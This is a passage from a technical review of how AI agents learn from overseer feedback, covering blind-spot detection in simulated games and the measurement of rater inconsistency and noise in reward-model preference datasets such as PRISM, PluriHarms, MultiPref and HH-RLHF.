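If 20% of states are blind spots and blind spots receive refusals 10% of the time, ten approvals of a state lower the probability that it is a blind spot from 20% to 8%.

The formula uses the same *r* for every blind spot, which can make the model overconfident about rare dangers. Suppose most blind spots receive refusals half the time, so *r* is about 50%. Ten approvals in a row then lower the estimated probability of a blind spot to about 0.02%. But a state that is dangerous in only 5% of cases has a 60% chance of receiving ten approvals in a row.

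The agent also needs to predict blind spots in states it has not visited. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learns to do this from the features the agent does record. This works only if blind spots correlate with those features, as they would if ambulances tended to be a certain size. Because blind spots are usually rare, the researchers repeat examples of them in the training data until the two classes are balanced. They then set the cutoff so that, on held-out data, the model flags the same share of states as the Dawid-Skene step estimated.

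### The Catcher and FlappyBird experiments

The researchers tested the method on two simple video games, each with a training version and a changed version that represented the real world. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to catch falling fruit. In the changed version, some of the fruit on the right side is bad. The agent should move away from bad fruit and loses 100 points for being directly under it, but it records only the positions of the fruit and the paddle.

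In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird between pipes and learns in training to fly high as it approaches them. In the changed version, some pipes are copper. The bird should approach these low and loses 100 points for flying high, but the agent does not record what the pipes are made of.

The overseers were simulated and never refused an action by mistake. The researchers trained an agent that could see every feature, then used its estimates to calculate each action's loss, which is how much worse the action was than the best one. The strict overseer accepted only the best action. The lenient one accepted any action whose loss was below a cutoff, set at the 95th percentile of all possible losses in Catcher and the 70th in FlappyBird.

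The first test used mismatch feedback in Catcher and compared Dawid-Skene with a majority vote and with training on every label separately. The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of blind spots the model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Dawid-Skene did much better than both alternatives on random samples, but no better than the majority vote on demonstrations from a lenient overseer.

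The next test kept Dawid-Skene and varied the feedback. "Seen" states appeared in the feedback and "unseen" states did not.

| Feedback in Catcher | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, judged | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random, mismatch | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstration, judged | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstration, mismatch | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
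| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

With a strict overseer, random sampling scored 0.996 on seen states and corrections scored 0.478, although both had correct judgements of the agent's own actions. The scores differed because the overseer judged different situations. Random sampling covers the whole game, but putting a real car into random situations to collect labels isn't realistic. An overseer who corrects the agent steers it away before it reaches the worst states, and one who demonstrates the task never goes near them.

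The researchers then let the agent play with the finished model. Whenever the model flagged a state, the agent asked for the best action and took it. These are the results for FlappyBird:

| Agent | Strict: reward | Strict: steps with a question | Lenient: reward | Lenient: steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
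| Demonstration, judged | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Demonstration, mismatch | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |

With corrections from a strict overseer, the agent asked on 21% of steps and closed about half the gap between never asking and always asking. The researchers did not test an agent that asked at random on 21% of steps, which would have shown how much of the gain came from choosing which states to ask in. They note that their model treats a needless question and a missed blind spot as equally bad, and that a lower cutoff would suit cases where mistakes do more harm.

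More accurate labels made the agent perform worse in one case. With a lenient overseer, the agent that learned from judged demonstrations earned less than one that never asked. The demonstrations showed the bird flying low early in its approach to copper pipes. The agent would have flown higher, which the overseer still accepted at that point, so the model marked those early states as safe. The agent then flew into dangerous states that no demonstration covered. The mismatch version wrongly flagged the early states, and the resulting questions kept the bird on a safer path.

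### When the overseer refuses by mistake

The constraint on safe states means that a single slip can turn a safe state into a blind spot. Suppose an overseer mistakenly refuses 2% of safe actions, independently each time. After *n* labels, the chance that a safe state has at least one refusal is

$$1-0.98^n$$

The table compares this with a real blind spot where the action is dangerous in 10% of cases and the overseer always refuses the dangerous ones.

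| Labels for the state | Safe state flagged | Blind spot flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 12% |
| 10 | 18% | 72% |
| 35 | 51% | 99% |
| 50 | 64% | more than 99% |
| 100 | 87% | more than 99% |
| 200 | 98% | more than 99% |

More feedback therefore makes the flags less useful. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 states are blind spots of this kind. With 10 labels per state, the rule flags about 36 blind spots and 174 safe states, so 17% of its flags are correct. With 50 labels per state, it flags all 50 blind spots and about 604 safe states, so 8% of its flags are correct. The states the agent visits most often also get the most labels, so the agent would ask needlessly in its most routine work.

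The random forest may smooth out some isolated errors, but it cannot correct the estimated share of blind spots, because its cutoff reproduces that estimate. In this example, the estimate would be about 65% or more instead of 5%. With enough labels, the agent would ask everywhere. That is safer than never asking, but it takes up the overseer's time and defeats the purpose of the model.

A developer can instead allow for slips by building a 2% refusal rate for safe states into the model. Suppose 5% of states are blind spots and receive refusals 30% of the time. After ten labels, the probability that a state is a blind spot is about 4% with one refusal, 45% with two and 94% with three. If the slip rate is unknown, the ordinary Dawid-Skene algorithm can estimate it, as it already does for the mismatch feedback.

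The drawback is that the agent may now ignore a valid refusal. As with the log of closed doors, we cannot tell from the counts alone whether 2% of cases are dangerous or the overseer mistakenly refuses 2% of safe cases. Showing the overseer each refused case again would help. If the mistakes are independent, the overseer would wrongly refuse both times in only 0.04% of safe cases. A rule that flags a state only after the overseer refuses the same case twice would wrongly flag 2% of safe states after 50 labels, instead of 64%, and would need about one extra question per safe state.

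### What the 2020 version changes

*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) drops two other assumptions. The overseer can now demonstrate any acceptable action, chosen at random, instead of the best one, and the agent no longer has to learn the best policy in the simulator. But the method still assumes that an overseer who judges the agent's action never rejects a safe one.

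The table shows their results in Catcher with demonstrations. "Labelling accuracy" is the share of states that Dawid-Skene classified correctly.

| Demonstrations | Agent's policy | Labelling accuracy | F1, seen states | Reward | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Best | 48% | 0.134 | 44.9 | 29% |
| Acceptable | Best | 93% | 0.628 | −9.7 | 15% |
| Best | Imperfect | 39% | 0.333 | 53.9 | 51% |
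| Acceptable | Imperfect | 94% | 0.481 | 17.7 | 9% |

Labelling was nearly twice as accurate with imperfect demonstrations as with perfect ones. When the demonstrations were perfect, the agent and the overseer always agreed on the left-hand side of the screen, where all the fruit was good, but sometimes made different, acceptable choices on the right. Dawid-Skene separated states with no mismatches from states with any, so it labelled many safe states on the right as blind spots. When the overseer varied their actions, every safe state had some mismatches, and the real blind spots could be distinguished because they had more.

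Relaxing the assumptions improved the labelling but not the reward, although the abstract reports that it helped the models perform better. Dropping both assumptions cut the reward from 44.9 to 17.7, though the agent also asked far fewer questions. With imperfect demonstrations, the algorithm underestimated how common blind spots were, so the agent asked too rarely. The researchers got better results by combining labels from perfect and imperfect demonstrations. They used the third that came from perfect demonstrations to estimate how common blind spots were, and the rest to find them.

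The researchers also improve how the agent learns from corrections. The agent learns to predict which states follow which, then copies each refusal to the states it would probably have reached if the overseer had not stepped in. This raised the reward in both games. The researchers warn that the method may flag safe states, and mistaken refusals would make this worse. If each refusal is copied to the next three states, a safe state can receive mistaken refusals from the three states before it. With ten labels on each of these four states, the chance of falsely flagging the safe one rises from 18% to 55%.

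*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) allows for human error, but its method needs features that correlate with the agent's mistakes. It first looks for features that help predict the human's actions and that the agent learned to ignore in the simulator. When the human and the agent then choose different actions, the method attributes the difference to an agent error if one of these features is present, and to random human error otherwise.

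The 2019 method treats unexplained disagreement as noise, while the constrained model treats every refusal as evidence of missing context. If the car has a detector that recognises 30% of ambulances, the car can learn to hand over control in those cases. But when the detector misses an ambulance and the human pulls over, the 2019 method counts the human's correct action as a mistake.

### Corrections from real people

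Ramakrishnan and colleagues left tests with real people to future work, and later studies suggest that real corrections do not fit the constrained model well. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. According to action values estimated with a separately trained reference policy, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections. The other corrections were not necessarily mistaken, since both actions may have been poor. But relative to the best available action, the robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times.

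People tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress. A rule based on the quality of the robot's current action, much like the simulated overseers in Catcher, was right in 11% of the cases where it predicted a takeover. Random guessing at the overall takeover rate was right in 8% of such cases, and a rule based on recent progress was right in 18%. A takeover therefore often reflects the previous few seconds, so a learner that attributes it to the current state may flag the wrong state.

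Late reactions cause the same problem. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a car that drifts off its path and is corrected only just before it hits a tree. The state where the drift began then counts as approved. In their experiments, human experts sometimes failed to react in time or waited to see whether the car would recover. The researchers ask experts roughly how late they were, then compare whole stretches of driving that did and did not end in a takeover to estimate which actions were to blame. In simulated tests, this method outperformed those that ignored the delays.

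*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) replaces the rule that a refusal is proof with a model of how likely a person is to step in. The person compares the value of what they would do with the value of what they expect the robot to do. If their own action is worth *g* more and the effort of stepping in is *c*, they take over with probability Φ(*g* − *c*), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With *c* = 1, they take over 16% of the time when *g* is 0 and 98% of the time when *g* is 3.

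In this example, a takeover multiplies the odds of the larger difference, relative to no difference, by about 6, while silence divides them by about 37. Silence is therefore the stronger evidence about the situation the person is watching, but it provides no information about look-alike situations that have not yet come up. The person also acts on what they expect the robot to do, so they may stop a robot that was about to do the right thing.

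## Asking the same person twice

Much of the advice so far depends on how often overseers contradict themselves about an unchanged case. Basich and colleagues assume that this rarely happens, and the blind-spot model assumes that overseers never refuse a safe action. Hardly anyone measures how often overseers contradict themselves. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Abercrombie and colleagues of papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. Of its more than 80,000 papers, 56 reported asking the same annotators to label something again.

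Very few of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had tried asking the same person twice. One said, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Another thought repeats mattered most for subjective tasks, because people's understanding of what they are labelling changes as they work, so a changed answer may be an improvement rather than a mistake. There is also no agreed practice on details such as how long to wait before asking again.

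### A repeat test after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a planned repeat test on chatbot answers. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The chatbot had used personal information about the participant in only one answer of each pair. Participants could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

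We can convert this figure into an error rate. Suppose that each person really prefers one answer in each pair, and picks the other by mistake with probability $e$, independently each time. Their two choices match if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $A$ is

$$A=(1-e)^2+e^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e=\frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

For 68% agreement, $e$ is 20%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

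| First answer | Same preference on repeat | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 29% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 15% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 20% |

If everyone preferred the same answers and made these errors independently, two different people would disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of comparisons, as often as one person disagrees with themselves. So if a developer finds 32% disagreement between raters on a task like this, that is no evidence that the raters want different things. If the figure were 42%, the extra 10 percentage points would be evidence of lasting differences between people, by the covariance identity from the section on identifiability. This study's data can't be used to make the comparison, because each participant judged answers to their own questions.

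The 20% figure is rough. Even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, which puts the error rate between about 13% and 31%. The comparisons come from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is larger. The gap between slight and strong preferences could also be chance. If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six. Coin tosses would produce 17 or more matches out of 29 about 23% of the time.

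The implied error rate also depends on how ties are counted. All 75 comparisons began with a preference for one answer, and a participant who later chose "about the same" apparently counts as having changed their mind. If half of the 24 changes were moves to a tie, participants kept the same preference in 51 of the other 63 comparisons, and the implied error rate falls to 11%. The treatment of ties made a large difference in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where two people comparing AI-generated research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time but contradicted each other only 10% of the time.

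The calculation also assumes that every comparison is equally error-prone. The same 68% would result if people had firm preferences about 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest. Which explanation is right affects whether a developer should collect more answers. If every pair has a 20% error rate, the majority of five answers would be wrong only 6% of the time. If people are tossing a coin on a pair, more answers would not help, because they have no preference to find. A third answer from each person would not separate these explanations, since all three answers would match 52% of the time under both. With four answers, an even split would occur on 15% of pairs under the first explanation and 24% under the second.

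Repeat agreement also helps interpret a reward model's accuracy. The paper's model predicted 72.8% of participants' strong preferences, compared with 59.6% for a language model asked to judge directly. Participants' own second answers matched their strong first preferences 73.9% of the time, only slightly more often than the paper's model did. Under the error model above, even a perfect model of what people really prefer would score about 85%.

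### Other tasks and longer delays

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found higher repeat agreement on a different task. Their annotators rated how similar two chatbot responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a delay, with the responses in reverse order. In three sets of 24 repeats, they gave exactly the same rating 16, 18 and 19 times, or 74% overall, even though matching one of five ratings is harder than matching one of two sides. Judgments of whether two texts are similar may be more stable than choices about which one to receive.

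Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, found less stability. Raters scored texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of them rescored 250 of the texts. The correlation between first and second scores was 0.58 for one rater and 0.42 for the other, where 1 would mean a perfect linear match.

The selection of texts probably lowered these figures. The researchers had chosen 220 of the 250 because one rater's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Choosing texts this way also picks out rating mistakes, and an independent mistake is unlikely to recur on the same text. This may help explain why the two raters' second scores agreed better with each other, at 0.68, than with their own first scores. If lasting differences between the raters had caused all the original disagreement, they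 should have disagreed again the second time.

Slips may not be the whole explanation, however. A fourth rater's scores for these texts correlated at only about 0.4 with the second-round scores, so the two returning raters may also have changed in similar ways.

One rater felt that after several subjective texts in a row, they had started looking for signs of objectivity, and so scored the next text as more objective than they otherwise would have. The texts appeared in random order, so this effect would look like occasion noise to anyone who did not know the order. A developer could log the order and correct for the effect, but would not want a reward model to learn it as a preference.

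### Searching for accidental repeats

Existing datasets sometimes contain repeats that nobody planned. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for them in two datasets. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then measured how similar two lists were on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They counted two prompts from the same rater as similar if they scored at least 0.9 in one dataset or 0.7 in the other. They called the rater inconsistent if the rater's two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

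| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median rater's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

These rates depend heavily on the choice of threshold. Ghafouri and colleagues justify 15 points as roughly one standard deviation of the differences in a rater's scores. But if those differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of them will be larger than one standard deviation, however careful the rater is. When the researchers used each rater's own standard deviation as the threshold on a wider set of PluriHarms pairs, 31% of the pairs differed by more than that.

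The PRISM row also seems to combine two different sets of pairs. An appendix uses the same similarity threshold but counts 43,933 similar pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The row's median of 56.4% is much closer to that figure than to the row's own 19.9%. PRISM has 8,011 opening prompts with up to four answers each, or up to 48,066 pairs of answers to the same prompt, so the larger set probably consists mostly of such pairs. A rater who scores a good answer 80 and a bad one 40 would then count as inconsistent, even though raters are supposed to score good and bad answers differently.

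The smaller set has a milder form of this problem. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers.

### Similar prompts that differ in what they ask

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built *PluriHarms* to study disagreement about harm. Each of 100 people rated 150 prompts once, from 0 (harmless) to 100 (most harmful), so the dataset contains no repeat ratings, only similar prompts. Some of these similar prompts may differ in harm by design, because the researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from benign to clearly harmful, and could keep up to two of them in the final set.

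Ghafouri and colleagues' 673 similar pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. The researchers judged that in four of the seven, the two prompts differed in how harmful they were. In one pair, for example, the first prompt asks how a named school records and shares pupils' grades, and the second asks what personal details the school holds about them. Raters gave the first an average score of 28 and the second 51.

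For these four pairs of prompts, about 106 of the 392 score differences were larger than 15 points in the direction the researchers expected. The headline count of 240 inconsistencies includes them, although in each case the rater had noticed a real difference.

The three pairs the researchers considered equivalent are a fairer test. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdowns.

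But even here the wording affected the group's scores. The first reactor prompt averaged 80 and the second 65. Random slips around a shared score would mostly have cancelled out. Perhaps "ignoring alarms" makes the danger more obvious. A reward model is given the full text of both prompts and could learn this difference, so it isn't unpredictable noise. The developer still has to decide whether the difference reflects a considered view of harm or only a reaction to an alarming phrase.

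Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software had average scores of 48 and 49, but 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. One prompt specifies that the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps, so raters may have reacted to these differences in wording. Without a second rating of each prompt from the same raters, we cannot tell whether they did or whether they made slips.

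### The 44 identical items in PRISM

PRISM offers something closer to a true repeat. From the 65 pairs with identical prompts and answers, Ghafouri and colleagues kept the 44 in which the answers also came from the same model. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The researchers sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Pairs | Average gap | Example |
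|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: the rater misreads the task or answer | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
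| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | Agreement with a statement condemning leaders of insurrections scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers assigned the categories mainly from the content of the exchange, not from information about the rater. For instance, they asked whether they could imagine someone having a stable preference about a greeting. This method makes a strong link between content and category very likely, yet they cite that link as evidence for the categories, noting that all 18 pairs with generic content were non-attitudes. They acknowledge that they cannot observe what raters were thinking, and that a missing preference and a very unstable one can produce the same scores. As the section on identifiability explained, telling the two apart requires letting people say they have no preference.

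We also can't tell from the 44 pairs how often people contradict themselves. The researchers chose only pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points, and they do not report how many identical items received similar scores.

The way PRISM collected its scores suggests another explanation. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe how participants typed an opening prompt, saw answers from up to four models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers in each later turn. Participants therefore always scored an answer within a conversation, usually with other answers in view. Their scores in the opening turn also decided which model they talked to next.

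Ghafouri and colleagues' filter required the prompt, answer and model to match, but not the other answers shown or the earlier conversation, and either could change the score. A rater might give a plain reply to "Hello" 100 beside three worse replies and 50 beside a warmer one. One rater gave the same reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" scores of 100 and 50, but the right score may depend on what the advice was. The other answers and the earlier conversation are both hidden context for a reward model that scores each answer separately.

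Some pairs may come from a single occasion. In later turns, both answers come from the same model and could occasionally be identical, in which case the participant would have scored them side by side. This cannot explain all three scores for the reply to "Hello", because a later turn shows only two answers.

Noise surely explains some of the contradictions. Participants could not see the number that the slider recorded, so even someone who remembered their earlier judgement could not easily give the same score again. Kirk and colleagues accept that the scale adds some noise within each person's ratings. Context also doesn't explain a score of 47 for a reply that only repeats the user's message.

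PRISM groups the answers that a participant saw together, so researchers could check how much this context affects scores. They would take all identical items, including those with similar scores, and compare the gaps between their scores when the neighbouring answers also matched with the gaps when they did not. If the gaps were just as large when the neighbouring answers matched, context would be a poor explanation for them.

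### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent raters judge content as less harmful, and that removing them reverses the majority's harm judgement for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here, because PluriHarms has no repeats. The researchers used language models to sort the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, they then calculated

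$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the same size from that rater's scores}}$$

This ratio can be high even for someone who never contradicts themselves. Suppose two perfectly consistent raters score every prompt either 0 or 100. The strict rater scores 70% of all prompts at 100, and 90% of those in a theme about serious harms. The lenient rater scores 30% of all prompts at 100, and 50% of those in the theme. The strict rater's ratio is (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.43, and the lenient rater's is (0.5 × 0.5)/(0.3 × 0.7) = 1.19.

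The lenient rater appears almost three times as inconsistent only because their dividing line falls in the middle of the theme. In the real data, raters with above-median ratios gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the others, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and their average score was −0.65. The example shows that the measure itself could produce at least part of this pattern, so the pattern only weakly supports the first section's claim that inconsistency leans towards permissive judgements.

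To see how filtering raters affects labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 (7.3%). The reported 18.6% matches only the sum of these two percentages, so removing the less consistent half apparently changes about 11% of verdicts.

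Removing a random half of the raters would also change some verdicts, and the researchers do not report that comparison. Changes are especially likely in PluriHarms because nearly two thirds of its prompts were meant to come from the middle of the harm scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. If it removes lenient people rather than careless ones, it will make the labels stricter without making them more accurate.

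### Planning repeats in advance

Deliberately repeating items avoids most of these difficulties and doesn't have to cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label, so repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

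They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater to estimate each person's consistency. For two-way choices, that many will identify only extreme cases. If a developer gives each rater 20 repeats and requires 14 matching answers, someone who answers by coin toss would pass about 6% of the time, but someone with the 68% agreement rate from the three-day test would fail 47% of the time. The agreement rate pooled across a whole project is much more precise, and it is the figure a developer needs to set the error rate in a noise model.

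A good repeat of a rating on a screen like PRISM's would show the same neighbouring answers and the same earlier conversation. In a second group of repeats, the developer could change only the neighbouring answers. If raters contradict themselves on 10% of the exact repeats and 30% of the changed ones, most of the instability in the second group comes from changing the neighbouring answers.

### Different meanings of "helpful"

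Asking the same question again cannot show that raters have understood it differently from one another. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three people asked which answer is more helpful. One takes this to mean more informative, another more emotionally supportive, and the third easier to act on. Each may apply their own meaning consistently and so give the same answer every time.

Suppose one rater always tries to pick the more informative answer and another the more supportive one, and each picks the wrong one by accident 5% of the time. Each rater contradicts themselves on 9.5% of repeated pairs. If the more informative answer is also the more supportive one in half of the pairs, the raters disagree with each other on 9.5% of those and 90.5% of the rest, or 50% overall. The developer would correctly conclude that the disagreement is persistent. But the raters might still agree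 completely about which answers are informative, which are supportive, and when each quality matters, so it would be a mistake to assume that they want different chatbots and train a separate reward model for each.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria and testing statistically whether different groups respond differently to the same item. A simpler check is to ask some of the questions again more specifically, such as "Which answer contains more useful information?", and repeat others with the original wording. If the two raters' disagreement falls from 50% to about 10% with the specific question but stays at 50% with the original, the word "helpful" was the problem, and the developer should rewrite the instructions.

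If the raters still disagree when asked which answer they would rather receive in a particular situation, that is evidence that they want different things. Clearer instructions would not remove that difference.

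## Disagreement in preference datasets

In most datasets for training reward models, each person judges a pair of responses only once, so researchers cannot directly measure how much of the disagreement comes from slips. They have instead looked for its causes by reading the contested pairs and by studying which answers a model can predict.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with every rater's individual answers. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses and could call a pair a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out preferences from the scores. They counted a pair as contested if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this rule, 39% of MultiPref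 pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs are contested. The original release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement.

The researchers then read samples of contested pairs and noted the likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
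| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Some of these causes are missing context. Given the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server," the model introduces itself as a database in one response, and shows a command line and waits in the other. Whoever wrote the prompt presumably knew which they wanted, but the raters had to guess. The right technical level also depends on who is asking. Preferences about length could be lasting tastes or could depend on the situation a rater imagines. Even the last row is mixed, because it covers both raters who missed an error and raters who noticed it but thought it unimportant.

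Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than from rater error. The table supports this only weakly, because they looked for causes only in contested pairs. If 40% of the pairs that raters agreed on also differed noticeably in length, we could learn little from the length figures about why people disagree.

Ordinary carelessness could produce as many contested pairs as MultiPref contains, so their number doesn't settle the question either. Suppose all raters share the same preferences and each independently picks the wrong response 12% of the time. The chance that four raters do not all agree is then 1 − 0.88⁴ − 0.12⁴, or 40%, which is about the share of contested pairs in MultiPref. At the 20% error rate implied by the three-day repeat test in the previous section, it would be 59%. These figures ignore ties and the rule about slight preferences.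 Raters had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% of MultiPref pairs, which is harder to explain by carelessness, but the three-day test implied an error rate of 15% even for strong preferences.

### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored two responses about as far apart when annotators disagreed over which was better as when they agreed. A reward model that accounted for disagreement would give the two responses in a contested pair similar scores.

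To measure this, they used the size of the score difference to predict which pairs were contested. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair looks more contested than a randomly chosen pair from the comparison group, so random guessing gives 0.5. The standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than random guessing. One possible reason is that a pair counted as contested only if someone had a strong preference, so its two responses probably differ in some obvious way.

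Training on every rater's answer instead of the majority's did not make the model better at identifying contested pairs, as the AUROC went from 0.458 to 0.438. The model became less confident in general, even on agreed MultiPref pairs, where the average probability it gave to its preferred response fell from 79% to 67%.

Language models acting as judges also failed to detect disagreement. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 73.1% of pairs where raters agreed and 73.8% of pairs where they disagreed. It could recognise ties, picking a winner in only 42.6% of the pairs that most raters called a tie. This failure affects how developers compare chatbots. Zhang and colleagues identified 50 especially divisive prompts in a public benchmark. On 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always favoured the response that complied.

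### The 39% noise estimate for HH-RLHF

In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Pan and colleagues estimate that 38.97% of its labels are noise, meaning that they differ from an unobserved true preference. They used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags labels that contradict a model's confident predictions, and it flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. The same procedure gave estimates of 1.44% and 47.77% for two of the other datasets they checked.

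This procedure can flag correct labels. The HH-RLHF training set has 160,800 comparisons, exactly half of 321,600, so Pan and colleagues apparently counted the two responses in each comparison as separate samples, one good and one bad. A good response that lost to a better one would then be labeled "bad". Suppose raters never make mistakes and each comparison pairs two responses of random quality. A response better than 70% of the others would still be labeled "bad" in 30% of its comparisons. Across all responses, even a model that knew each one's exact quality would disagree with 25% of the labels. Cleanlab would flag only the more confident of these disagreements, but every label it flagged would be correct.

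Judging some comparisons on harmlessness and others on helpfulness could also produce false alarms. A polite refusal may win on harmlessness but lose on helpfulness. Pan and colleagues assume that similar texts deserve similar scores, so if the two conversations are alike, one of the labels will look like a mistake.

Results from a different paper suggest that 39% is too high a rate for random errors. If 39% of labels were wrong in a way that nobody could predict from the text, no model could match more than 61% of them. But a reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained for helpfulness matched 72.6% of the human choices in the helpfulness test set, so at most about 27% of those choices can be unpredictable errors. If half the comparisons concern helpfulness and the training labels are as reliable as the test labels, about 51% of the harmlessness labels would have to be wrong to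 bring the average up to 39%, slightly more than if they had been chosen at random.

Pan and colleagues use the estimate to decide how much data their training method should ignore, which for HH-RLHF would be 39% of the samples. They tested the method on three other datasets with low noise estimates, to which they added errors by flipping labels at random. Those tests show that the method can remove artificial errors, but they don't show what it would lose in a dataset where raters applied two criteria.

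### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues used the same dataset to look for hidden context. In their method, distributional preference learning, a reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In the simpler version, the scores for response *a* follow a bell curve with mean $\hat\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma(a)$. When a rater prefers *a* to *b*, the training loss is

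$$-\log\Phi\big(d/\sqrt{v}\big)$$

where *d* is the mean score of *a* minus the mean score of *b*, *v* is the sum of their two variances, and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A second version, called categorical, spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. In both, the spread represents variation that would remain however much data the developer collected.

The researchers summarise the spread with a version of r², a statistic commonly used with regression models:

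$$r^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\operatorname{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma(a)^2]}$$

This is the share of the variation in scores explained by the text of the prompt and response. The rest comes from hidden context, which by their definition includes momentary errors.

| Training labels | r², bell-curve version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
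| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

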